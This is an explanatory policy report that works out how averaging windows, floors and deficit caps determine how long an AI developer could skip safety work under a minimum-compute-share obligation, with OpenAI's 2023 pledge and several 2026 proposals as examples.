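# Averaging windows and timing rules for AI safety effort obligations

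## What a safety effort obligation is and why it needs a time period

A safety effort obligation is a promise or legal duty that binds an AI developer to put at least a stated amount of resources into safety work, meaning work that makes AI models less likely to cause harm. The amount is usually a share of the developer's money, its researchers' time or its compute (its use of AI chips). Recent proposals tend to count compute because outsiders can detect and measure chip use more easily than effort. The best-known voluntary example is OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then. The AI Futures Project, in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), suggests a legal minimum of around 25 percent.

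A safety share is safety work as a fraction of all the resources counted. Both parts of the fraction build up over time, so nobody can check whether a developer used 25 percent of its compute for safety until the start and end dates are set. Those dates also determine what the developer may do in the meantime. If the 25 percent is an annual average, a developer can spend months making its models more capable and do the safety work later in the year.

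### What the share is a share of

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, use their chips in three main ways. They serve customers by running finished models to answer questions, write code and do other paid work. They do capability research, which includes training stronger models, running experiments on how to train them, and generating data. They also do safety research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) treats these as competing uses of one stock of chips, so an hour of chip time spent on safety research is unavailable for the other two.

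Gan starts with a developer that uses 50 percent of its compute for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for serving customers. This split is an assumption, but a plausible one. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI chip users explorer* estimates that OpenAI's 2025 compute was split roughly evenly between research and serving users, with more going to research the year before. The AI Futures Project proposes at least 70 percent for outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research that the developer publishes, leaving at most 5 percent for capability research.

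Percentages like these depend heavily on the denominator. Gan's 5 percent of all compute is 9 percent of research compute. The AI Futures Project's 25 percent of all compute would be 83 percent of research compute if customers got exactly 70 percent of the total, leaving 30 percent for research.

The numerator, the compute that counts as safety work, also needs a careful definition. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log every job in chip-hours, convert different chips into a common unit and sort the jobs by purpose. In their sample disclosure, 64 percent of compute goes to capability research, 19 percent to serving customers, 2 percent to serving customers whose exchanges the company later trains on, 4 percent to classifiers that watch for misuse, and 4 percent to research with little capability benefit, while 7 percent sits idle. The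 company's safety share is 8 percent if watching for misuse counts as safety work and 4 percent if it doesn't. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, think the boundary of capability work is too fuzzy for any exact classification, and would rather label harmless work as capability work than miss work that does advance capabilities.

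Timing is a separate problem, and it remains even if everyone agrees on what counts.

### Windows and floors

The averaging window is the period over which an auditor adds up the work before comparing the safety share with the required share. The developer complies if the safety share, *S*/*C*, is at least the required share, *r*, where *S* is the chip-hours of safety work in the window and *C* is all the chip-hours counted in it.

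A fixed window has set start and end dates, such as a calendar quarter, and the count resets to zero when it ends. A rolling window always covers the most recent period of a given length. On June 30, a 90-day rolling window reaches back to April 2, and on July 1 it reaches back to April 3, so the developer must meet the minimum share over a new 90-day period every day. A continuous floor requires the developer to meet the minimum share at every moment, without averaging, or in practice in every very short period, perhaps an hour or a day.

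The choice of time period matters because very different conduct can produce the same average. Suppose three developers each use 1 million chip-hours of compute a quarter for research, excluding compute used to serve customers, and each must use 25 percent of it for safety research. Over a year, that is 1 million of 4 million chip-hours. The steady developer uses 25 percent for safety research every day. The early developer does only safety research from January through March and only capability research for the rest of the year. The late developer does only capability research through September and only safety research from October through December.

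| Safety share | Jan–Mar | Apr–Jun | Jul–Sep | Oct–Dec | Annual test at 25% | Quarterly test at 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady developer | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | Passes | Passes every quarter |
| Early developer | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | Passes | Fails three quarters |
| Late developer | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | Passes | Fails three quarters |

All three pass the annual test with exactly the same score. Only the steady developer passes the quarterly one.

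The quarterly test also gives the early and late developers the same result, even though they did their work in opposite orders. The early developer did a year's worth of safety research before training its new models, while the late developer trained its models first and may have been using or selling them for months by October. Gan gives a reason the order could matter. In Gan's model, safety knowledge scales down every later hazard, so a discovery that halves the danger does so only for the months still to come. Anthropic's chief executive has a similar worry about sequence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues for slowing capability gains so that risk prevention has time to keep up.

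A developer that does its safety work late in the year gives its researchers stronger models to study and work with, and the AI Futures Project thinks time spent with more capable AI is worth more. But an annual average lets the developer choose when to do the work without anyone having to show that late work is as good as early work.

### Keeping the ledger

The late developer's nine months of pure capability research are a burst, a period with little or no safety work. During a burst, the developer builds up a deficit, the amount of safety work it owes at a given moment. Counted from the start of the window, the deficit is *rC* − *S*. The late developer's deficit grows by 250,000 chip-hours a quarter and reaches 750,000 at the end of September. Catch-up is the safety work that brings the average back up. From October to December, the late developer has to do 1 million chip-hours of safety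 work, 750,000 to clear the deficit and 250,000 to meet the last quarter's requirement. This takes all of its research chips, so a developer that wanted to continue some capability research would have to start catching up sooner.

The early developer, by contrast, is 750,000 chip-hours ahead by the end of March and uses up that surplus over the rest of the year.

Whether the quarterly test stops either of them depends on whether the rule lets developers shift safety work between quarters. Carry-over means counting one window's excess safety work towards a later window. Borrowing means falling short in one window on the promise of doing more in a later one. Unlimited carry-over lets the early developer pass every quarter. The late developer can also pass every quarter if borrowing is unlimited within the year, which makes the quarterly rule equivalent to an annual one.

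The example also holds compute constant, which frontier developers do not. In Gan's scenario, the chip stock doubles every six months. At that rate, only about 14 percent of a year's chip-hours fall in the first quarter, and about 39 percent fall in the last. If an auditor divides the year's safety chip-hours by the year's total, the early developer fails the annual test despite spending three months on nothing but safety research, while the late developer passes by 14 points. If the auditor averages the daily percentages instead, both score about 25. The phrase "25 percent on average over the year" could mean either calculation, and under the first, a developer whose compute is growing can meet the requirement more easily by delaying its safety work.

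### Why a year could be a long time

A year is a natural accounting period, and in most industries safety money that arrives nine months late is still useful. AI may be different because of automated AI research, in which AI systems do much or all of the work of improving AI. Ordinarily, researchers think of ideas and write the code to test them, and compute runs the tests, as Tadepalli (2026) describes in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. AI systems can take over the researchers' part, and a company can run many copies of them at once. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a demonstration in which nine AI agents worked on an open-ended safety research problem for a total of 800 hours, or about 89 hours each. They closed 97 percent of the performance gap on the task, while two human researchers had closed 23 percent in a week. That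 is only one task, and Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that the company is still far from full automation. But its development is already running about twice as fast as last year, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). If each generation of models speeds up the research that produces the next, years of progress at the old pace could fit into months.

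As an illustration, the AI Futures Project supposes that 18 months pass between AI that fully automates coding and AI that outperforms top human experts at almost all cognitive tasks. Gan calls this the takeoff period and models it with research going ten times as fast at the end as at the start for the same compute. In this model, half of the capability gain comes in about the last three months, and Gan assumes that this half carries three quarters of the total hazard. The last 12 months then contain about 90 percent of the capability gain and 97 percent of the hazard.

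Those percentages depend on assumed inputs, and a slower or smoother takeoff would give milder ones. Still, they show what could go wrong with an annual average. If the accounting year began at month 6, an auditor could not find a developer in breach until the day the takeoff period ended.

### Three clocks

Requiring more frequent reports does not shorten the averaging window, because a timing rule contains three separate periods. The averaging window is the stretch of work over which the developer must meet its share. The reporting interval is how often the developer must disclose that share. The correction deadline is how long the developer has to make up a shortfall after failing a test.

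Dean and Larsen suggest, as an example, a public disclosure every two weeks that covers the compute used in those two weeks. If the obligation were annual, the late developer would publish nineteen reports in a row showing no safety work, without breaking any rule. Outsiders would know and might object, but a regulator would have nothing to enforce until the year ended. If the obligation were quarterly and the reports annual, a developer that failed in the first quarter would be in breach on March 31, but people outside the company might not find out until the following January.

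A published share can also come from a period that is neither a window nor part of a regular series. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of the company's compute allocation. Safety work took an estimated 6 percent of its research and development compute from July 13 to 20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). This is useful evidence about that week, but it may not reflect the full year. If the three developers in the example had published a snapshot for the same week, the steady developer would have shown 25 percent and the other two zero, even though the early developer had finished its safety work for the year in March.

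A long correction deadline can cancel the effect of a short window. Suppose the quarterly test gives developers 60 days to make up a shortfall. The late developer fails on March 31 and owes 250,000 chip-hours of extra safety work by May 30, on top of the 25 percent it owes for the new quarter, so its burst has to end in the spring. If the deadline is nine months instead, the first quarter's shortfall is due on December 31. The late developer can then keep to its original plan of doing no safety work until October without missing a correction deadline.

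## What existing pledges and proposals say about timing

Precedents for a safety effort obligation include OpenAI's voluntary pledge of 2023 and several proposals from 2024 and 2026. They define the percentage far more carefully than the period. OpenAI's pledge has already led to a dispute that slightly more specific wording could have prevented.

### OpenAI's 20 percent

In July 2023, OpenAI formed a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. In its announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company promised to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem, which it aimed to solve within the same four years.

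Both halves of that phrase are ambiguous. "Compute we've secured" could mean a stock of chips, which produce chip-hours every year, or a fixed quantity of chip-hours. "Over the next four years" could mean that OpenAI would give 20 percent throughout the period, or that it would use up a set amount by the end.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn 2024), published in Fortune, reported that OpenAI never gave the team clear metrics for calculating the 20 percent. One source said the pledge could have meant 20 percent each year for four years, 5 percent a year for four years, or 1 or 2 percent a year at first with most of the compute arriving in the fourth year. About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that the team never received anything close to 20 percent. OpenAI reset its compute budgets every quarter, and executives routinely refused the team's requests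 for more chips between budgets. The company disbanded the team in May 2024, ten months after announcing it.

Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to requests for comment. But the sources agreed on the main point, and Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, wrote publicly after resigning that it had sometimes struggled for compute. Kahn gives no figure for what the team received, so the evidence supports only "far less than 20 percent."

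### What the readings add up to

Suppose the chips OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could deliver 100 units of compute a year, and the company's total compute doubled every year, from 100 units in the first year to 800 in the fourth, for a total of 1,500. These numbers are illustrative, since OpenAI's announcement doesn't say how much compute it had secured. The table shows how many units the company would owe under each reading.

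| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total | Share of all compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the 2023 chips' output, every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 5.3% |
| 5% of the 2023 chips' output, every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 1.3% |
| 2% for three years, then the rest | 2 | 2 | 2 | 14 | 20 | 1.3% |
| Nothing until the last year | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 1.3% |
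| 20% of all compute, every year | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 300 | 20% |

The totals of 80 and 20 differ because of the ambiguity about chips. A fifth of a stock of chips, running for four years, yields four times as much as a fifth of one year's output.

Three of the readings come to the same 20 units, so they would give the same result in a four-year test. In this example, OpenAI has 800 units in the last year, so it could do all 20 units of work in about nine days by using every chip it had. It could wait until late June 2027 to start and still keep the promise.

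A fixed amount of compute also becomes a smaller share as the total grows. Even 20 units every year, the more generous reading of the 2023 wording, falls from 20 percent of the company's compute in the first year to 2.5 percent in the fourth. If compute doubled every six months, as Gan assumes, the fourth-year share would be about 0.3 percent. OpenAI has been buying far more compute than it held in 2023. In a later letter to the company, Senator Elizabeth Warren put its commitments at roughly $1.4 trillion over eight years, and its September 2025 deal with the chipmaker Nvidia alone covered at least 10 gigawatts of computing power.

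### How the wording changed

In July 2024, after Kahn's article, five US senators wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it still planned to dedicate 20 percent of "its computing resources" to AI safety research and, if not, what percentage it was using (Senator Schatz's office, 2024). The senators left out the pledge's phrase "secured to date," which made the promise sound much larger than it was.

OpenAI answered on July 31 that it would uphold the promise, NDTV reported. Its letter described the commitment as at least 20 percent of the resources it "had secured," over a "multi-year period." It also said the commitment had always covered safety work across the company, not just one team. The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted that the company was committed to giving "at least 20% of the computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company." In that sentence, he mentioned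 neither the 2023 cutoff nor any time period.

Taken literally, Altman's version corresponds to the bottom row of the table and would require 300 units, 15 times as many as the smallest reading requires. The letter to the senators loosened the deadline by referring to a multi-year period, which could last two years or ten.

The purpose of the compute also widened. In 2023, OpenAI reserved it for aligning superintelligence and described the new team's work as additional to existing work on the safety of current models. The 2024 wording, "safety efforts across the entire company", could cover both, which could make a large difference to how much compute counts. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reported overhead that the company attributes to new monitoring. If the overhead is 20 units for every 100 units of monitored work, monitoring takes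 about 17 percent of the combined total. OpenAI did not present this monitoring as a way of meeting its pledge, but it would have a reasonable case for counting it under the 2024 wording.

### Why nobody can call the pledge broken yet

If OpenAI owed 20 percent of its 2023 compute every year, Kahn's evidence shows that the Superalignment team fell far short in the first year. But it doesn't show how much alignment work other teams did, and OpenAI's announcement said it expected many teams to contribute. Disbanding the team therefore did not in itself break the promise.

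If the pledge meant 5 percent a year, OpenAI owed about 4 units by the time it disbanded the team, and "far less than 20 percent" doesn't show whether it had used them. If the company could leave everything to the fourth year, it owed nothing yet when it disbanded the team.

The four years of OpenAI's pledge end in July 2027. Until then, under the most lenient reading, a critic would have to show that OpenAI can no longer catch up, and compute is growing so fast that OpenAI will be able to catch up until the last days. Even afterwards, the critic would need to know how much compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 and how much it had since used for alignment. OpenAI did not promise to publish either number, and it did not name an auditor or specify a remedy.

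A quarterly minimum would have avoided most of this. OpenAI was already setting compute budgets every quarter, so it could have checked the share each time, and the team could have pointed to a specific shortfall in October 2023 instead of arguing about what the promise meant.

### A third of the budget

In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and other researchers called in Science for large technology companies and public funders to put at least a third of their AI research budgets into safety and ethical use. That share applies to a smaller base than OpenAI's 20 percent. Gan's example developer uses 55 percent of its compute for research, so a third of its research compute would be about 18 percent of its total compute.

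A budget usually covers a financial year, which suggests an annual window. But a budget is also a plan, so a company could set aside a third of its research money for safety in January, spend none of it until autumn, and say throughout that it was following the recommendation.

### Minimums that rise

The AI Futures Project's August 2026 proposal would phase in a minimum share of compute for safety. Regulators would start at around 5 percent, an amount small enough to do little harm if companies used all of it for capability research. Companies would have to publish the results and most of the code, so a company that used this compute for capability research would bear the full expense but share the benefit with its competitors. Auditors could approve exceptions, such as for code that would reveal a model's design. Regulators would adjust these rules until the work produced safety progress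 without much capability progress, and then raise the minimum to perhaps 25 percent.

This is a sensible way to test a rule that nobody has tried, but it leaves open how long the trial should last, and the passage on the safety minimum gives no averaging period. These two gaps interact if the minimum rises partway through an averaging period. Suppose it rises from 5 to 25 percent on July 1, auditors test the full calendar year, and a developer's compute is constant. If auditors apply each rate to its own half of the year, the developer must average 15 percent. If they apply 25 percent to the full year, a developer that gave exactly 5 percent through June must average 45 percent from July to December. Drafters can prevent this problem by starting a new averaging period whenever the rate changes.

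The start date is also unsettled. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could require companies to slow down today with little preparation, but its estimate of the effect of its minimums assumes they begin when AI can fully automate coding. Announcing a date creates another problem. In discussing a complete pause, the project notes that companies might generate training data in advance and use it later. A developer that expects a safety minimum next quarter has a similar reason to rush its capability research into this quarter.

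The project does set a period for another of its options, a ceiling on risk. Independent assessors would estimate the chance that a company's operations lead to an existential catastrophe, and the government might require that chance to stay below 1 percent a month. Assessors would have to estimate the risk in advance, because checking afterwards is useless if a single failure is irreversible, which is also a reason against long averaging windows.

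The project also has doubts about any constant percentage, even one that companies meet every day. Holding capability research to a fixed share of compute adds most of the extra time while AI is still relatively weak. The project would rather have that time later, when mistakes are more dangerous and AI systems can help more with safety research.

### A cap on capability research

Three months later, Dean and Larsen considered a cap that would hold capability research to 15 percent of compute from January 2027. They roughly estimate that it would delay the intelligence explosion (a rapid rise in capabilities as AI systems improve their successors) by a year. They think a year is probably too little to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments and companies to use the time to build a more durable system.

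A cap on capability research does not set a minimum for safety research. When Dean and Larsen shift compute in their sample disclosure, capability research drops from 64 to 19 percent of compute, serving customers rises to 51 percent, and research with little capability benefit rises to 11 percent. But the company could also stay under the cap by giving all the freed compute to customers and none to safety research. A government that wants more safety work as well as slower capability progress would need both a cap and a minimum.

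Dean and Larsen give the cap a start date, but where they introduce it they do not say whether it applies to each two-week reporting period or to a longer average. The difference would matter because the cap is meant to gain one year, and auditors who tested it on an annual average would first rule on compliance when that year was over.

Dean and Larsen's enforcement plan concentrates on honest reporting. Companies would first put the disclosures in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires of large AI developers. Dean and Larsen want to move the disclosures as soon as possible to a channel with real liability, such as financial disclosures or direct regulation. A company would then face punishment for publishing a false number, but punishing a company that truthfully reported using 30 percent for capability research would require a separate penalty. An earlier post from the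 same organization, *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026), treats audited reports as a first step that companies could take before anyone agrees on limits.

### Starting at a capability level

*We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), a proposal on the forum LessWrong, uses a measure of AI progress instead of a start date. Companies would devote 25 percent of their compute to safety by the time AI reaches 205 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models into a single score. The share would rise as capabilities increased further.

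The 25 percent comes from nuclear power, where ptd's low-end estimate is that safety often accounts for 20 to 30 percent of a plant's capital costs. The 205 points come from comparing two disasters. ptd puts the damage from the Chernobyl accident at $700 billion and the damage from a 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, arguably the worst AI attack so far, at $3 billion to $6 billion. The strongest public model at the time of the hack scored 169. Chernobyl's damage was about seven or eight doublings greater than the hack's, so if every 5 points doubles the danger, an AI that could do as much damage as Chernobyl would score 203 to 208.

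ptd admits that the assumption about doubling is heavily simplified and inaccurate. It converts a rough relation between two measures of capability into a measure of harm, and then extends it from a single incident. The calculation explains where the number came from, but it is weak evidence that 205 is the right place to start.

The demand also takes effect late. ptd cites an estimate of 210 points for AI that outperforms top experts at almost all cognitive tasks, so AI would advance through 36 of the 41 points between the Binance hack and that level before the 25 percent came due. ptd calls the demand obviously insufficient, but argues that companies might accept it and that it would set a useful precedent. That is a fair argument for a first agreement, but it would be stronger if the commitment included a smaller share before 205, because a company could otherwise do almost no safety work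 until it reached the threshold.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, also proposes a conditional rule. Policymakers would decide in advance which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks. Once a company crossed the threshold, policymakers would give it incentives to move resources elsewhere, for example to serving customers and building new applications.

Rules with a trigger need a starting point for the average. Suppose a developer has been spending 4 percent of its compute on safety when it crosses the threshold, and the rule requires 25 percent over a rolling 12-month window. The window initially covers a year in which the developer had no such duty. With constant compute, the developer would have to use every chip for safety work for about 80 days, and stop serving customers, to raise the average to 25 percent. Starting the count at zero on the day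 of the trigger avoids this, but the drafter then has to decide how soon to hold the first test.

### Laws without a percentage

American lawmakers have also pursued duties that don't depend on a safety share. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A developer could publish a framework and report its incidents on time while doing very little safety research.

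In September 2026, senators were discussing a broader "duty of care," under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Such a duty might deal with a burst better than an annual average would, because an official could question the burst while it was happening. But developers would have no number to plan around and might dispute what counts as reasonable each time.

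The table compares the proposals that do set a number. "Unspecified" means that the authors give no such term where they set the amount.

| Pledge or proposal | Amount | Start | Averaging window | Reporting interval | Remedy for a shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | 20% of compute secured by July 2023 | July 2023 | Four years, with no yearly split; later "multi-year" | Unspecified | Unspecified |
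| Bengio and others, 2024 | At least a third of AI research budgets | Unspecified | Unspecified, though a budget suggests a year | Unspecified | Unspecified |
| AI Futures Project, August 2026 | At least 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research, the latter starting near 5% | No fixed date; modeled from full automation of coding | Unspecified | Unspecified; auditors have extensive internal access | Unspecified |
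| Dean and Larsen, November 2026 | At most 15% for capability research; no safety minimum | January 2027 | Unspecified | Two weeks, as an example | Liability for false reports; unspecified for exceeding the cap |
| ptd, November 2026 | 25% of compute for safety, rising later | By 205 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index | Unspecified | Unspecified | Unspecified |

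## Calculating the longest burst a window allows

Most of these proposals don't specify the length of the averaging window, so whoever turns one into a rule will have to choose it. One way to compare lengths is to calculate the longest burst each would permit. The formulas and durations below are this report's own calculations. They show what a developer could do without breaking the rule, not whether a burst would do harm.

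### A single window

As before, *r* is the required share. Let *W* be the length of the averaging window, and let *m* be the largest share of its compute that the developer can switch to safety work. For now, compute is constant and the rule allows no carry-over or borrowing.

It helps to measure work in months of full compute, meaning everything the counted chips can do in a month. A window of *W* months requires *rW* of safety work. At its maximum share, the developer finishes that work in *rW*/*m* months and can use the rest of the window for a burst:

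longest burst in one window = *W* − *rW*/*m* = *W*(1 − *r*/*m*)

With a required share of 25 percent and a 12-month window, the developer must spend the equivalent of 3 months of its full compute on safety work. If it can switch every chip to safety work, this takes 3 months and leaves 9 months for the burst, as in the late developer's case. If it can switch only half its chips, the work takes 6 months and leaves 6 months for the burst.

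The value of *m* depends on what the rule counts. If it counts only research compute, *m* could be close to 100 percent. If it counts all compute, *m* is lower, because the developer probably can't stop serving customers for months at a time. OpenAI used about half its 2025 compute for research, so 50 percent is a reasonable guess for a similar developer. If the AI Futures Project's minimum of 70 percent for customers applied at every moment, it would reduce *m* to 30 percent and limit the longest burst in a year to 2 months.

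These values are guesses about how far a company would go, and a regulator that guesses too low will underestimate the burst. Using 100 percent gives the worst case.

### Two fixed windows in a row

With fixed windows, a developer can join two bursts without safety work across the boundary between windows. Suppose it does only safety work from January through March 2027, none from April 2027 through September 2028, and only safety work again from October through December 2028. Auditors find a safety share of exactly 25 percent in both years, but the developer has gone 18 months without doing any safety work.

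The longest burst is therefore twice as long as in a single window:

longest burst with fixed windows = 2*W*(1 − *r*/*m*)

The burst can't be any longer, because one that reached into a third window would leave the middle window with no safety work. But whenever *m* is at least twice *r*, the burst is at least as long as the window. In that case, a developer subject to an annual minimum of 25 percent could go 12 months with no safety work.

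A rolling window prevents this because it also covers the 12-month periods that run across New Year. The longest burst is *W*(1 − *r*/*m*), the same as in a single window, and the developer has to do safety work both before and after it. To take 9 months off from safety work, it must do only safety work for the 3 months before and the 3 months after.

The table gives the longest burst for a required share of 25 percent.

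| Averaging window | Rolling, *m* = 100% | Fixed, *m* = 100% | Rolling, *m* = 50% | Fixed, *m* = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual (12 months) | 9 months | 18 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| Quarterly (3 months) | 2.25 months | 4.5 months | 1.5 months | 3 months |
| Monthly (30 days) | 22.5 days | 45 days | 15 days | 30 days |
| Weekly (7 days) | 5.25 days | 10.5 days | 3.5 days | 7 days |

### How a court dealt with the boundary

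The European Union's top court faced the same problem in a case about police working hours. French rules limited officers to an average of 48 hours a week over fixed six-month periods, and a police union wanted a rolling period instead. Under the fixed periods, an officer could work 36 hours a week for three months, 60 for the next six, and 36 again for three more. If one period ends and the next begins halfway through the 60-hour stretch, the officer averages exactly 48 hours a week in each.

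The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-254/18* (2019) allowed fixed periods only if national law also ensures that average weekly working time stays within 48 hours in every six-month period that straddles two fixed ones. The arithmetic for this maximum also applies to a minimum safety share, since requiring at least 25 percent for safety work limits everything else to 75 percent.

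In *Opinion of Advocate General Pitruzzella delivered on 28 February 2019*, Pitruzzella (2019) had advised the Court that a rolling period was the best way to protect workers. He added that it would not always protect them better than a fixed one, because the length of the period and the limit also matter. The table shows this for safety work, where at *m* = 100 percent fixed quarters allow a burst of 4.5 months and a rolling year allows 9.

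Taken literally, the Court's condition is as strict as a rolling window. But auditors can limit bursts to the same length without running the test every day. If they check the previous 12 months at the end of each quarter, the longest burst is still 9 months at *m* = 100 percent. Suppose a burst lasts more than 9 months, and consider the latest 12-month test period that started no later than the burst. The burst began less than 3 months into this period, so it takes up more than 9 of the 12 months. That leaves less than 3 months for 3 months' worth of safety work, so the developer fails the test.

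In general, the tests can be up to *rW*/*m* months apart without lengthening the longest burst. If *m* were 100 percent and auditors checked the previous 12 months only twice a year, the longest burst would be 12 months.

### Adding a floor

A continuous floor set below the average makes a burst less extreme. Suppose the developer must keep its safety share at *f* or higher at all times and still average *r* over the window. It stays at the floor for *G* months, then works at its maximum share for the rest of the window. The two parts have to add up to the required amount:

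*fG* + *m*(*W* − *G*) = *rW*, so *G* = *W*(*m* − *r*)/(*m* − *f*)

With a floor of 10 percent and *m* = 50 percent, a 12-month window lets the developer stay at the floor for 12 × 0.25/0.40 = 7.5 months. Two fixed years in a row would allow 15 months.

The floor lengthens the burst, which was only 6 months without it, but reduces the developer's largest deficit in the year from 1.5 months of full compute to 1.125. The deficit is smaller because the developer now does some safety work throughout and has less to catch up on. At *m* = 100 percent, the burst lengthens from 9 months to 10, and the largest deficit falls from 2.25 to 1.5. A drafter who looks only at the length of the burst will therefore underrate the floor.

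### What network engineers do

Websites and network operators limit how many requests or how much data each user can send, and they face the same boundary problem. The simplest method counts requests in a fixed window and resets the count when the window ends. Guan (2026) explains in *Designing Scalable Rate Limiting Systems* that this lets users send double the limit around a reset. If the limit is 100 requests an hour and the count resets at noon, a user can send 100 requests just before noon and 100 just after.

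A rolling window solves this but has to store the time of each request. Guan calculates that storing these times takes 800 megabytes of memory for 1 million users with a limit of 100 requests each, compared with 16 megabytes for a fixed counter. The extra memory should not matter to an AI auditor, who needs only 365 daily totals of safety work and compute for each developer.

Another common method is the token bucket, which has no window. Each user has a bucket that fills with tokens at a steady rate, and each request uses one. Once the bucket is full, further tokens are lost. A user who has been idle can therefore send a burst, but only as large as the bucket. *Token Bucket Rate Limiting*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of a bucket that holds four tokens and gains one every 3 milliseconds. A sender can send four packets at once, wait 12 milliseconds for the bucket to refill, and send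 four more. Anthropic's *Rate limits* page describes the same method for its API customers, whose capacity refills continuously instead of resetting at fixed intervals.

Engineers can also limit how fast a burst can go. *Specification of Guaranteed Quality of Service*, an internet standard by Shenker, Partridge and Guerin (1997), combines a token bucket with a peak rate, and a sender must respect both over all time periods. A continuous floor has much the same effect as a peak rate. If at least 10 percent of compute must always go to safety work, at most 90 percent can go to everything else.

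A network's rate limiter can refuse a request before it goes through, but an auditor usually finds out about an AI developer's chip-hours after the developer has used them.

### Capping the deficit

The equivalent of a token bucket for safety work is a cap on the deficit. The rule says that the deficit may never exceed *B*, measured in months of full compute. A developer that does no safety work adds *r* to its deficit every month, so from a zero balance it reaches the cap after this long:

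longest burst from a zero balance = *B*/*r*

If the deficit is capped at 0.75 months of full compute and the required share is 25 percent, a burst can last 3 months. With a 10 percent floor, the deficit grows by only 0.15 a month, so the developer can stay at the floor for 5 months.

*m* does not appear in this formula, so the regulator doesn't need to guess how much compute a developer could switch to safety work. There are also no window boundaries to exploit. *ALBUS* (2023), a paper on detecting bursts of network traffic, uses the leaky bucket, the mirror image of a token bucket. A leaky bucket flags a sender exactly when the traffic in some period, of any length, exceeds the steady rate times that length plus a fixed allowance. Similarly, a developer that stays under the deficit cap must do at least *rT* − *B* of safety work in every period of *T* months. With the cap of 0.75, the guaranteed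 minimum is zero over 3 months, 12.5 percent over 6 months and 18.75 percent over a year.

These guarantees hold only if the balance can't go below zero. If the developer can first save up a surplus of 0.75 months of full compute, the burst doubles to 6 months. Token buckets avoid the equivalent problem by discarding any tokens that arrive when the bucket is full.

Cloudflare's *How we built rate limiting capable of scaling to millions of domains* objects to leaky buckets because the average rate and burst allowance are not always easy to tune. Tuning should be easier for a safety rule, because once the drafters agree on the longest acceptable burst, they can multiply it by the required share to get the cap. If they accept 2 months at 25 percent, the cap is 0.5 months of full compute.

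A deficit cap is weaker against small, steady shortfalls. A developer that gives 20 percent instead of the required 25 adds only 0.05 to its deficit each month and takes 15 months to reach a cap of 0.75. It would fail a quarterly test at the end of the first full quarter. The developer could also build up the full deficit once, return to 25 percent, and never make up the shortfall. To have another full burst, it would first have to clear the deficit, which takes *B*/(*m* − *r*) months at its maximum share. That is 1 month if it can use all its chips for safety work and 3 months if it can use half.

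### When compute is growing

The formulas so far assume constant compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025, which means it doubled every six months, as in Gan's scenario. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic could each quadruple their computing power again in 2026. It also warns that growth may slow within a few years, once the largest developers use most of the world's AI chips and can expand only as fast as the industry makes more. The November figures in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* show little sign of a slowdown, with compute spending growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

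When auditors compare total chip-hours over the year, a developer whose compute is growing benefits from delaying its safety work. This is why the late developer passed so easily once its compute was growing.

To calculate how much time a developer saves by waiting, let *g* be the factor by which compute grows over the window, and assume it grows smoothly. Let *x* be *r*/*m*, the fraction of the window's chip-hours that pass while the developer works at its maximum share. Then:

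time needed if the safety work comes first = *W* × ln(1 + *x*(*g* − 1))/ln *g*

time needed if it comes last = *W* × [1 − ln(1 + (1 − *x*)(*g* − 1))/ln *g*]

The table applies these formulas to an annual window with *r* = 25 percent and *m* = 100 percent. The middle row uses the growth rate that Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives for the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide.

| Growth in compute | Safety work first | Safety work last |
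|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 months | 3.0 months |
| Doubles every 9 months (about 2.5 times a year) | 4.2 months | 2.1 months |
| Doubles every 6 months (4 times a year) | 4.8 months | 1.8 months |

At the fastest rate, a developer that waits until the end of the year can have a burst of 10.2 months instead of 9. It does as many chip-hours of safety work as a developer that starts in January, but it stops its other work for less than half as long. By then it also knows roughly how much safety work it owes. A developer that does its safety work first has to predict how many chips it will have in December, and if it guesses too low, it will fail the test.

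Fixed annual windows still have the boundary problem, because a developer could do its safety work first in one year and last in the next, for a burst of 7.2 + 10.2 = 17.4 months. A rolling window limits the longest burst to 7.2 months, compared with 9 when compute is constant, because a developer has to rely during a burst on safety work it did earlier, when it had fewer chips.

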